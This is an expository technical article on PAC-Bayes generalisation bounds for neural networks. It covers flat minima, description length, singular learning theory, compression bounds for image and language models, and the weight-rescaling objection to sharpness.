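If *βσ*²*h* is 9,999 in some direction, the posterior's width there is *σ*/100 and the direction contributes 4.6 nats, of which 4.1 are KL divergence and 0.5 come from the higher loss. If *βσ*²*h* is 0.01, the direction contributes only 0.005 nats. Directions start to contribute substantially at a curvature of about 1/(*βσ*²). Above that, making a direction a hundred times more curved adds only 2.3 nats, so the number of curved directions usually matters more than how curved they are.

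If the minimum is a distance *m* from the prior's centre, the direction contributes an additional ½*βhm*²/(1 + *βσ*²*h*). This is close to *m*²/(2*σ*²) for a sharp direction and zero for a perfectly flat one, whatever the distance.

When every direction is sharp, the total is close to half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, plus a term that is the same for every solution. Jia and Su (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization*, use this log-determinant to measure sharpness and prove a PAC-Bayes bound that contains it. They note that David MacKay derived a similar formula in 1992 for comparing minima by Bayesian methods. MacKay's work made the term "Occam factor" familiar. In the quadratic case, this factor is the product over all directions of the posterior width divided by the prior width, and the total above is minus its logarithm.

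### When a flat region helps

A flat region improves the bound only under two conditions, and curvature at the trained solution guarantees neither of them.

Training error has to be low across the whole region, because the bound contains the average error over the posterior. Suppose that widening a region raises its prior mass from 10<sup>−1,000</sup> to 10<sup>−100</sup> but also raises the average training error from 0 to 5%. With 60,000 examples, the bound on test error rises from 3.8% to 7.2%, so the narrower region gives the tighter bound. The Hessian is not a reliable guide to the average error, because it describes the loss only very close to the minimum. In a million dimensions, typical draws from the posterior land far from the centre, where the quadratic approximation may be badly wrong, so one has to measure the error on actual draws.

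The region also has to lie near the bulk of the prior, *P*. Dziugaite and Roy suppose that SGD finds good solutions only when a large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds them, and they expect a useful bound if that volume is "not too far from the mass of *P*".

Ordinary volume cannot replace prior mass here because it can be infinite, as Scherlis and Belrose found for some regions around trained networks. In a collection of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels near the edge are blank in every image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the network's behaviour on those images. Such a region still has finite mass under a bell-shaped prior. Rescaling the weights can also change a region's ordinary width without changing the function.

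### Flat regions as short messages

The calculation has an older interpretation in terms of messages. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace the minimum description length principle, which favours short descriptions of the data, to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen.

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied this principle to neural networks. They imagine a sender who has the training inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its errors so the receiver can reconstruct the outputs exactly. If the sender transmits every weight at the same precision, using a code based on a bell-shaped prior, minimising the message length is equivalent to training with ordinary weight decay. But this wastes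 bits, because many weights could be much less precise without affecting the predictions.

Their solution is known as the bits-back argument. The sender chooses a posterior for each weight, uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value from it, and transmits that value with a code based on the prior. If the prior has width 1, the posterior has width 1/100 and the value is accurate to a millionth, transmitting it takes 14.7 nats on average. After receiving all the weights and errors, the receiver can reconstruct the outputs, repeat the sender's training and arrive at the same posterior. The receiver can then use the posterior and the transmitted value to recover the random bits, which amount to 10.6 nats. The sender could have used those bits for another message, so they don't count towards the weight's description length. That leaves 4.1 nats, which is the KL divergence calculated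 earlier for a direction that needs a precision of *σ*/100. The choice of a millionth makes no difference, because greater accuracy adds the same number of nats to the transmitted value and to the recovered bits. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the idea to earlier work by Wallace in 1990.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method by training a network with 521 weights to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from only 105 examples. On 420 other molecules, its squared error relative to always guessing the average was 0.967 with no limit on the information in the weights, 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay and 0.286 with the new method.

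However, the shortest description Hinton and van Camp found was of a useless network. All its weights were equal except for the bias of the output unit, and its relative error was about 1. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing the weights. To avoid that solution, they started training with only 5% of the weights' description length counted in the objective and raised the share gradually. This produced a better network with a longer description. The result doesn't contradict any PAC-Bayes theorem, but it is an early reason not to rank networks by description length.

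They also used the data to choose the prior, a mixture of five bell curves, and ignored the small amount of information needed to transmit it. A valid PAC-Bayes bound would have to account for the prior's dependence on the data.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber searched for flat regions directly, first in the 1994 paper and then in a longer journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997). Around each solution they drew a box with sides parallel to the axes, and made each side as long as possible while keeping the training error below a chosen tolerance everywhere in the box. Apart from a constant, the number of bits needed to describe the weights is minus the logarithm of the box's volume. Their algorithm minimised this number together with the training error.

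One test of flat-minimum search used 200 noisy training points, for which the lowest possible test error was 9.27%. Ten networks ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above this with standard training, and at most 0.25 points above it with flat-minimum search. The search also switched off all but one hidden unit, so the test cannot separate the benefit of flatness from that of a smaller network.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber considered it an advantage that their method does not require choosing a good prior. In PAC-Bayes terms, ranking boxes by volume alone amounts to using a uniform prior, which does not penalise distance from a centre. Jia and Su point out that boxes parallel to the axes may greatly underestimate flatness in large networks. For example, if a valley 10 units long and 0.01 wide runs diagonally, its area is 0.1, but the largest such box inside it has an area of only 0.00005.

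Counting both the weights and the errors still works at larger scale. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that deep networks can compress their training data even when the compressed size includes the encoded parameters.

### Where the quadratic picture fails

Large networks have many directions with no curvature. If a network with one output and a squared-error loss fits the data perfectly, each training example adds at most one curved direction to the Hessian. With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, at least 940,000 directions have zero curvature. The Hessian's determinant is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Jia and Su have to assume that minima are isolated, and in practice they estimate the determinant from the non-zero eigenvalues. The formula with ln(1 + *βσ*²*h<sub>i</sub>*) still works, because a direction with zero curvature adds nothing.

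The 940,000 guaranteed flat directions are not enough for a useful bound. Most of the other 60,000 directions must be nearly flat too. If each of them instead needs a precision of *σ*/100, the KL divergence is about 246,000 nats and the limit on test error is 98%. The number of guaranteed flat directions is also the same for correct and random labels.

The loss may still rise along a direction with zero curvature. It could rise as the fourth power of the distance, for instance, and the Hessian would be the same as if the loss never rose. Directions with zero curvature are called degenerate. They can arise when a hidden unit is always off or when two units do the same thing, because different changes to the weights then have the same effect or none. A model that has points with degenerate directions is called singular, and Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how volume behaves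 around those points.

Let *V*(*c*) be the volume of the region where the loss on new data is less than *c* above its minimum. If the loss is quadratic in all *d* directions, each width is proportional to √*c*, so *V*(*c*) is proportional to *c*<sup>*d*/2</sup>. In the singular case, Watanabe's theory replaces *d*/2 with an exponent *λ*, called the learning coefficient:

*V*(*c*) ∝ *c*<sup>*λ*</sup> for small *c*,

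sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. This *λ* has nothing to do with the one in Catoni's bound. It is never larger than *d*/2, and it can be much smaller.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate the difference with two losses that each have two parameters. For *w*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>², *λ* is 1, which is *d*/2. For *w*<sub>1</sub>²*w*<sub>2</sub>⁴, it is 1/4. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1 and *c* is 0.0001, the first loss is below *c* on about 0.008% of the square and the second on 19%. Lowering *c* by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first area by the same factor, but the second only about tenfold. Lau and colleagues also interpret *λ* as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

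The KL divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound therefore grows more slowly with the amount of data. With *n* examples, a Bayesian posterior concentrates on parameter settings whose loss is within roughly 1/*n* of the minimum. The prior mass of that region is proportional to *n*<sup>−*λ*</sup>, so the posterior's KL divergence from the prior is about *λ* ln *n* plus a constant, whereas the quadratic picture would give (*d*/2) ln *n*.

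The same expression also predicts test performance. If a Bayesian forecaster predicts the examples one by one, averaging over the posterior each time, the total log loss after *n* examples is about *nL*<sub>0</sub> + *λ* ln *n*, where *L*<sub>0</sub> is the lowest loss the model can reach. The next example adds about *L*<sub>0</sub> + *λ*(ln(*n* + 1) − ln *n*), which is close to *L*<sub>0</sub> + *λ*/*n*. The expected generalisation error of the Bayesian prediction, measured as log loss above the minimum, is therefore about *λ*/*n*.

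This result requires independent examples and a bounded parameter space. The model and the prior must satisfy smoothness conditions, and the true distribution must either be in the model or differ from it in a controlled way. The number of examples must grow large while the network stays the same size. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD.

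*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) proves a version for a finite number of examples. The proof assumes the loss does not fluctuate too much relative to its average excess, and the inverse temperature per example is small enough. With high probability, the average excess loss under the Gibbs posterior is then at most a constant times (*λ* ln *n* + ln(2/*δ*) + *C*)/*n*, where *C* does not depend on *n*.

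For ReLU networks, they combine this with an earlier result that *λ* is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If a network with 1,000 parameters can compute the true function, *λ* is at most 500, even when the trained network has a million parameters. This is a precise version of the claim that large networks do well on simple tasks, but it assumes that a small network can compute the true function.

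The constant *C* can be a serious problem. Wang and Yang also study filling in the missing entries of a large table by modelling it as the product of two thinner tables. For 10,000 rows, 20 columns, an inner dimension of 10 and a true rank of 2, their formula gives *λ* = 10,090, while half the number of parameters is 50,100. But their upper limit for *C* grows with the square of the inner dimension, faster than *λ* does. The theorem guarantees that *λ* dominates only when *n* is extremely large.

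### The learning coefficient of one solution

Watanabe's *λ* describes the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient, which is the same exponent for the region around a single minimum. This coefficient does not change under a smooth, invertible change of variables in that region.

To estimate it, they run a noisy version of SGD that explores parameters near the trained solution, measure how much the training loss rises on average, and multiply this rise by *n*/ln *n*. The quadratic calculation shows why this works. In that calculation, each sharp direction added half a nat to *β* times the average loss, and each free direction added nothing. If *β* is *n*/ln *n*, the estimate is therefore half the number of sharp directions. Degenerate directions each count for less than a half.

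The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters without nonlinear units, where the correct values are known. Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR10, changing one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated coefficient and higher test accuracy. Because nobody knows the true coefficient of such a network, they relied only on comparisons between similar networks.

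A lower coefficient *λ* does not always mean a larger region, because the volume also depends on the constant in front of *c*<sup>*λ*</sup>. The PAC-Bayes bound depends on the volume itself, so the constant affects it too. At *c* = 0.001, lowering *λ* by 100 reduces the KL divergence by about 690 nats, but a difference in the constants could easily cancel that. Scherlis and Belrose therefore prefer to estimate the volume at a chosen tolerance rather than the rate at which it shrinks.

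### Three kinds of volume

Researchers use "volume" to mean the prior mass of any one of three sets of parameter settings. The bounds in this table again assume 60,000 examples and no training errors, and the masses are invented for illustration.

| Volume | Settings included | What the bound applies to | Example mass | Limit on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local volume | Settings around the trained one that behave almost the same | A randomly perturbed copy of the trained network | 10<sup>−10,000</sup> | 32% |
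| Function volume | All settings that compute the trained network's function | The trained network itself | 10<sup>−3,000</sup> | 11% |
| Volume of all interpolating solutions | All settings with zero training error | A random network that fits the data | 10<sup>−1,000</sup> | 3.8% |

Function volume can be far larger than local volume. If a layer has 1,000 hidden units, we can renumber them in 1,000! ways, about 4 × 10<sup>2,567</sup>, without changing the function. Under a prior that treats all units alike, each renumbering turns the region around the trained network into another region with the same prior mass and the same errors. If these regions don't overlap, spreading the posterior evenly over them instead of placing it on one reduces the KL divergence by about 5,900 nats. In the table's example, this alone would lower the first limit from 32% to 25%, without making any region flatter.

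A bound based on function volume needs no random perturbation, because all the parameter settings it includes make the same predictions. However, two settings rarely give exactly the same outputs, so the bound needs a coarser definition of a function, such as the labels that a network gives to a finite set of images.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, base their bound on the volume of all interpolating solutions. If we go through the training examples one at a time and discard every network that gets the current example wrong, the share of the remaining prior mass that we keep at each step is the chance that a random network that fits all the earlier examples also gets the new one right. The mass left at the end, *P*(*A*), is the product of these shares. Apart from a small term, the limit on test error is 1 − *P*(*A*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>, where *n* is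 the number of training examples. This is one minus the geometric mean of the shares. A large volume therefore means that random networks that fitted the earlier examples usually predicted the next one correctly.

With random labels, almost none of the prior mass is on networks that fit every training label. There are 10<sup>60,000</sup> ways to assign ten classes to 60,000 images, and each network produces exactly one of them, so the average labelling has a prior mass of 10<sup>−60,000</sup>. For that mass, the bound on test error is 90%, the same as random guessing.

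The volume of all interpolating solutions is the same whichever solution training finds, so Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge that their bound cannot capture differences between training algorithms. The bound is for a network drawn at random from all those that fit the data, and it applies to a network trained with SGD only if SGD samples those networks in roughly the same way.

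## How tight are the bounds for real networks?

For image classifiers, PAC-Bayes bounds range from several times the test error to within about half a percentage point of it. Most of the difference comes from the prior. With a generic prior, the bounds on error in two-class digit classification are 16% to 22% for networks with a test error of about 3%. With a prior trained on part of the data, the bound for the full ten-digit task can be as low as 1.55%, for a network with a test error of 1.04%. Priors that favour compressible networks also give non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of parameters.

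### Searching for a broad region

The earliest bounds of this kind were for tiny networks. In 2001, Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, used networks with two hidden units and only 100 or 200 training examples. They built the posterior by measuring how much noise each weight could tolerate:

1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Take one weight at a time, hold the others fixed, and find the amount of Gaussian noise that lowers training accuracy by a chosen amount, such as 1 or 5 percentage points.
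3. Noise on all the weights at once does more damage, so shrink every noise level by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy is back to the chosen amount.
4. Draw many noisy networks to estimate the average training error, and put this and the KL divergence into the Langford-Seeger bound.

The prior was a bell curve centred at zero with the same width in every direction. A weight that hardly affects the predictions tolerates a lot of noise, so it adds little to the KL divergence.

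The resulting bounds were below 1, which was 100 to 1,000 times lower than the best earlier kind of bound for neural networks, which could exceed 100. The bound was only a rough guide to when to stop training. It was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both test problems, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on one and 18,000 on the other.

Testing weights one at a time fails in a large network, because a single weight often has a negligible effect on the training error by itself. Dziugaite and Roy therefore used gradient descent to find all the noise levels together. Their task was a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which the network has to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They trained networks on 55,000 images with SGD until the training error was almost zero. Starting from that solution, they then minimised

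average training loss over *Q* + √( (KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(*n*/*δ*) + *u*) / (2(*n* − 1)) ),

where *u* is a small charge for choosing the prior's width. The posterior *Q* is a Gaussian with a separate centre and width for each weight, so the KL divergence is the sum of the costs of the separate directions.

At each step, the algorithm draws one noisy network and adjusts the centres and widths to reduce the objective. Widening the posterior lowers the KL divergence but eventually raises the loss, so the search in effect finds how far the region of good solutions extends around the trained one. After 200,000 steps, Dziugaite and Roy computed the final limit using the actual error rate and the tighter Langford-Seeger bound.

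Renumbering a network's hidden units produces copies of a solution that compute the same function. Accounting for every copy in a layer of 600 units could reduce the KL divergence by at most ln(600!), about 3,200 nats, but the calculation seems infeasible. Centring the prior on the network's random starting weights also helped with this problem, because those weights already fix one numbering, which training is unlikely to change. Dziugaite and Roy got much better bounds this way than with a prior centred at zero.

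They chose the prior's width after seeing the data, which a union bound allows. The permitted variances are 0.1 × *e*<sup>−*j*/100</sup> for *j* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The *j*th gets a share 6/(*π*²*j*²) of the failure probability *δ*, and the shares add up to 1. The union bound therefore adds a term *u* = 2 ln *j* + 0.5 nats. At *e*<sup>−6</sup>, the variance where their search started, *j* is about 370 and *u* is about 12 nats, which is tiny compared with a KL divergence of thousands.

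The table gives their results. Each bound holds with probability 96.5%.

| Hidden layers × units | Parameters | Test error after SGD | Stochastic network: training error | Stochastic network: test error | KL divergence (nats) | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
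| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

Local volume makes these bounds useful. In the smallest single-layer network, the KL divergence is 5,144 nats, or 0.011 nats for each of its 471,000 weights. It would be the same if about 1,250 directions in parameter space needed a precision of a hundredth of the prior's width and all the others were unconstrained. The largest network has five times as many parameters, but its KL divergence is only two thirds higher. By comparison, the best known upper limit on the smallest single-layer network's VC dimension is 26 million, hundreds of times the number of training images.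 A bound based on the size of the weights also became vacuous on this task, within a fraction of the first pass through the data.

With random labels, the KL divergence was 39 times as large as with correct labels, and the square-root penalty alone came to 1.35. The penalty was this large partly because the search failed to find a better posterior. Using the prior itself as the posterior would have given a KL divergence of zero and a bound only slightly above 50%, but the search stopped at a posterior still far from the prior, with a training error of 11%. The correct-label bounds may also be looser than necessary, because the noise on each weight is independent of the noise on the others, so the posterior can't follow a valley of low loss that runs diagonally to the weight axes.

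### Priors trained on part of the data

The KL divergence is large because a generic prior can't anticipate where training will end. A prior that has seen some of the data can do this much better. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the general recipe. Split the training set in two, and use the first part to train a prior *P*<sub>1</sub>. Then choose the posterior and evaluate the bound on the *n*<sub>2</sub> examples in the second part:

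kl(*r*<sub>2</sub>(*Q*)‖*R*(*Q*)) ≤ (KL(*Q*‖*P*<sub>1</sub>) + ln(2√*n*<sub>2</sub>/*δ*)) / *n*<sub>2</sub>,

where *r*<sub>2</sub>(*Q*) is the error on the second part only. The prior is independent of these examples, as the theorem requires, while the posterior can depend on all the data.

Using some of the examples to choose the prior leaves fewer to count in the bound's denominator. If half of the examples are used this way, the KL divergence has to fall by more than half before the bound improves noticeably. If 90% are, it has to fall to less than a tenth of its original value.

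*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), also by Dziugaite and Roy, tried to avoid this drawback by using the same data for the prior and the bound. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect an algorithm's output. A prior chosen this way depends only weakly on the data, and a correction term in the bound can account for the dependence. The bounds were still loose. For a fully connected network on ten-class MNIST, the tightest bound was 21% at a test error of 12%. More accurate networks, with a test error of 6%, had a bound of 65%.

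In *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) studied how good a prior can be if it doesn't depend on the training examples. For a fixed training method and a bound that is linear in the KL divergence, the best such prior is the average of the posteriors over all possible training sets. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it depends on the unknown data distribution. It can also give a worse bound than a prior that depends on some of the training examples. The researchers constructed a linear classification problem with 100 training examples, in which the early examples influence the final weights most. Noise in those examples makes the weights hard to predict in advance, so even the ideal prior gives a vacuous bound. When the prior depends on the first 24 examples, the bound is about 15%.

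To apply this to networks, they ran SGD twice from the same starting weights and with the data in the same order, once on the full training set and once on only the first part of it. The posterior was a Gaussian centred on the final weights of the full run, and the prior was a Gaussian of the same width centred on weights from the partial run. Because the widths were equal, the KL divergence depended only on the width and the distance between the centres. SGD was fairly predictable once they had fixed the beginning of the run, which suggests that most of its variability arises early in training.

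The best bound on ten-class MNIST was about 11%. Reaching a lower training error made the bound looser, apparently because the extra training steps moved the weights in ways that the partial run did not predict. Dziugaite and colleagues also optimised the posterior directly instead of fixing its centre at the SGD solution. On CIFAR10, this gave a stochastic network with a test error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%. The same architecture trained with ordinary SGD had a test error of about 16%.

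In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) obtained bounds much closer to the test error. They trained the centre of the prior on a subset of the images, then trained the posterior with an objective that follows the Langford-Seeger bound more closely when the loss is small. The table compares these priors on ten-class MNIST with generic ones centred on random starting weights.

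| Network | Prior centred on | KL divergence per example (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Random starting weights | 0.1383 | 9.51% | 9.21% | 31.55% |
| Fully connected | Weights trained on a subset | 0.0010 | 2.04% | 2.02% | 2.79% |
| Convolutional | Random starting weights | 0.1039 | 5.35% | 5.13% | 21.65% |
| Convolutional | Weights trained on a subset | 0.0001 | 1.27% | 1.04% | 1.55% |

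For the convolutional network, the trained prior reduces the total KL divergence from about 6,200 nats to fewer than ten. The posterior has hardly moved from the prior, and the network at the prior's centre already had a test error of 1.04%. The KL divergence is small because training on the first subset had already found nearly the same solution, so it is not evidence that the final solution occupies a large share of parameter space under a generic prior. The bound then mostly measures the error on images that the prior did not see.

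With the generic prior, getting the tightest possible bound may require accepting a less accurate network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also trained the convolutional network with an objective that counts only a tenth of the KL divergence. The test error fell from 5.13% to 1.54%, but the bound rose from 21.65% to 36.45%. The trained prior largely removes this conflict because there is a good solution close to its centre.

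### Compressing the network

Compression bounds need neither a broad region around the solution nor a prior trained on the data. The prior comes from a file format fixed in advance, which gives more mass to networks with shorter files. Wilson describes the calculation for a file of *C* bits: train a network by any method, measure its training error and file size, and substitute

ln(1/*P*(*h*)) ≤ *C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C*

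into the Occam bound. The term 2 ln *C* pays for making the code self-delimiting, so that the decoder knows where the file ends.

The file has to be very small. Even a file of 100,000 bits, for which the Occam bound was 83%, allows only 0.06 bits per weight for the small Inception network from the random-label experiment. Rounding each weight separately uses far more than that. In 2018, Wenda Zhou and colleagues set most of a network's weights to zero and stored the rest at low precision. They obtained a bound of 46% on MNIST and a non-vacuous bound on ImageNet.

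Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further in 2022, in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. Their method restricts training to a small random subspace:

1. Fix the network's starting weights and a random matrix, both generated from a known seed. The decoder can regenerate them, so they take up almost no space in the file.
2. Train a short list of numbers. The matrix turns this list into a change in all the network's weights.
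3. Round the numbers to a few shared values and encode the more common values with fewer bits.

For example, 1,000 numbers at 3 bits each make a file of 3,000 bits, however many weights the full network has. With 50,000 examples, the bound on test error is then about 14 percentage points above the training error. A smaller subspace or coarser rounding shortens the file but makes the training data harder to fit.

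Lotfi and colleagues showed that test error on CIFAR10 was at most 16.6%, with 95% probability, using a prior trained on part of the data. Without that training, the bound was 58.2%, still well below the 90% error of random guessing. The prior can make such a large difference that bounds are hard to compare without knowing where their priors came from.

Volume still matters for compression bounds, but less directly. Rounding the numbers in the file works only if the network tolerates small changes to them, which means the solution must be flat within the subspace. Restricting the network to a small subspace saves far more bits than rounding does, and that saving comes from the design of the code. Two solutions with equally flat surroundings can have very different file sizes if only one lies in the subspace.

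### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the preceding ones. Its usual loss, measured in bits per token, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The theorems are hard to apply here because this loss has no upper limit (the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero) and because the tokens in a text are not independent.

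In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues dealt with the unbounded loss by mixing the model's predictions with random guessing. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the model gives the next one probability *p*, the smoothed model gives it

(1 − *α*)*p* + *α*/*V*.

The loss then cannot exceed log<sub>2</sub>(*V*/*α*), which is about 22 bits with 50,000 tokens and *α* = 0.01. Smoothing adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss on any token. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound must be lower than that to be non-vacuous.

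They handled the dependence by treating whole documents as the independent examples. Independence is more plausible for documents than for tokens, but counting documents makes the sample much smaller. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, a billion tokens count as only a million examples, and the square-root penalty is about 32 times larger than it would be for a billion independent examples. The bounds were non-vacuous for models of up to 849 million parameters, but only when the models were compressed so severely that they produced poor text.

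In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues derived a bound that treats each token as a sample. Their proof uses the difference between each token's actual loss and the loss expected from the preceding text. This difference averages zero whatever came before, even though the tokens depend on each other. A running total of such differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can drift. The result has the same form as the Occam bound, with the number of tokens as the sample size. The larger sample allows milder compression, and the method gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters.

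However, the new bound limits a different kind of error, the loss on a freshly drawn next token after each context in the training text. It doesn't cover the loss on entirely new documents, where the contexts would also be different.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Marc Finzi and colleagues used martingales to study why larger language models generalise better. A compute-optimal model's size and amount of training text are chosen together to get the lowest loss from a given amount of computation, which empirically means about 20 tokens per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, the model file then takes 0.2 bits per training token. With the 22-bit maximum loss above, the penalty from Azuma's inequality is about 5.9 bits per token at every scale, so file size alone gives larger models no advantage.

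Finzi and colleagues identified two other quantities that do improve with size. The first is the variance of the loss, which is lower in larger models. Azuma's inequality uses only the largest possible loss, but they proved a version of a sharper result, Freedman's inequality, in which the penalty also depends on how much the loss varies in practice. The second is the increase in loss caused by rounding the parameters, which is smaller in larger models at a fixed number of bits per parameter. A larger model can therefore have a tighter bound even though its compressed file is longer.

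They attribute the smaller rounding damage in larger models to spare precision in the weights. On the compute-optimal path, a model's capacity to store information grows faster than the rate at which it takes in new information. This tolerance of rounding again resembles flatness, although the bound uses the file size and the measured loss after rounding rather than the volume of a region.

### What a held-out test set would certify

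A test set gives a bound without any prior over parameters. If the trained network is fixed before anyone looks at *m* test images, its errors on them are independent, and the binary KL bound needs only the confidence term ln(1/*δ*)/*m*. The bound does not depend on the number of weights or the volume around them.

A few held-out images can give a bound as tight as the PAC-Bayes bounds from generic priors. If a network classifies 20 held-out images correctly, its test error is at most 15.4% with 96.5% confidence. Dziugaite and Roy's best bound, at the same confidence, was 16.1%. A network with a test error of 1.8% has about a 70% chance of classifying all 20 correctly. The CIFAR10 network trained with ordinary SGD has an error of about 16%, and a test set of 10,000 images gives an upper bound of about 17% with 95% confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound for the less accurate stochastic network is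 23%.

PAC-Bayes bounds come closer to test-set bounds when the prior is trained on part of the data, but the test-set bound is usually still tighter. Picard-Weibel and colleagues found that it was tighter in 13 of 14 published cases. For the convolutional network with a test error of 1.04%, the PAC-Bayes bound on the error is 1.55%, while the bound from MNIST's 10,000 test images is 1.3%.

PAC-Bayes has a practical advantage when labelled data are scarce, because the examples used to compute the bound can also help to train the posterior. The bound can also help to choose between networks. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training set, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that lower bounds generally went with lower test errors, so they used the bound to choose training settings without a separate validation set. Choosing the best of many networks on one test set makes its measured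 error too low, but a union bound can correct for this while raising the limit on the true error only slightly. If the convolutional network had been the best of 600 on the same 10,000 test images, the corrected limit would be 1.54%, about the same as the PAC-Bayes bound.

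## If rescaling the weights changes flatness but not the function, what is left of the argument?

Sharpness measured directly in the weights can't determine test error, because rescaled copies of a network compute the same function but can differ in sharpness without limit. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem because the prior fixes a scale for the weights. Researchers have also repaired the measures of flatness, but every repair has a drawback. The only repair that removes the problem completely replaces flatness with the total prior mass of a function.

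### Many copies of one network

A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so doubling its input doubles its output. Dinh and colleagues based their objection on this property. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and we multiply all its first-layer weights by a positive number *α* and divide all its second-layer weights by *α*. The first change multiplies the hidden units' outputs by *α*, and the second cancels this. The network's output stays the same for every input, and so does its test error.

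The smallest example has two weights and computes *f*(*x*) = *w*<sub>2</sub> max(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*, 0). Suppose the only training example is *x* = 1 with a correct output of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive weights, the loss is ½(*w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> − 1)², which is zero whenever *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> = 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function because their weights have the same product. If we add 0.1 to the second weight at (1, 1), the output rises to 1.1 and the loss to 0.005. At (10, 0.1), the same change doubles the output to 2 and raises the loss to 0.5, a hundred times as much.

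In general, the rescaling divides the curvature along first-layer weights by *α*² and multiplies it along second-layer weights by *α*². In the example, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is *w*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>², which rises from 2 at (1, 1) to 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Increasing *α* further would raise it without limit.

Other measures of sharpness fail in the same way, including the highest loss within a fixed distance of the solution. The setting (0.1, 10) computes the same function but is only 0.1 away from (0, 10), where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 0.5. Allowing for a few sharp directions doesn't help either. Dinh and colleagues prove that in deeper networks a rescaling can make nearly all the non-zero eigenvalues large at once, if the smallest layer has few enough weights. They could not find a similar failure for a measure used by Keskar and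 colleagues that searches for the highest loss only within a random subspace.

Rescaling also changes plain geometric volume. If the layers have *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> weights, the rescaling stretches a region by *α* in *n*<sub>1</sub> directions and shrinks it by *α* in *n*<sub>2</sub> directions, multiplying its volume by *α*<sup>*n*<sub>1</sub>−*n*<sub>2</sub></sup>. With three weights in the first layer and one in the second, *α* = 10 makes the region 100 times larger. A network with 784 inputs, 600 hidden units and ten outputs has 470,400 first-layer weights and 6,000 second-layer weights, ignoring biases. Rescaling this network with *α* = 1.01 multiplies the volume by about 10<sup>2,007</sup>.

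If the layers are the same size, the volume around each copy stays the same, but the copies continue without end. In the two-weight example, the loss is below 0.005 whenever *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> is between 0.9 and 1.1, which gives a strip along the curve *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> = 1. The part of the strip with *w*<sub>1</sub> between 1 and 10 has an area of 0.46, and so does each further tenfold range, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network lies in a low-loss region of infinite volume, unless one of its layers is all zeros. If flatness means the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low, all these minima are equally flat.

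### What the objection refutes

For any solution that generalises well, there is another that generalises exactly as well and is as sharp as we like. Raw sharpness therefore can't be what makes a network generalise badly.

Flatter networks could still predict better among those that training reaches, because training doesn't choose arbitrarily between rescaled copies of the same network. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, rescaled networks during training and found that flatness soon returned to a more typical value as training continued. A correlation between flatness and generalisation is therefore compatible with the rescaling objection, but something other than sharpness itself would have to explain it.

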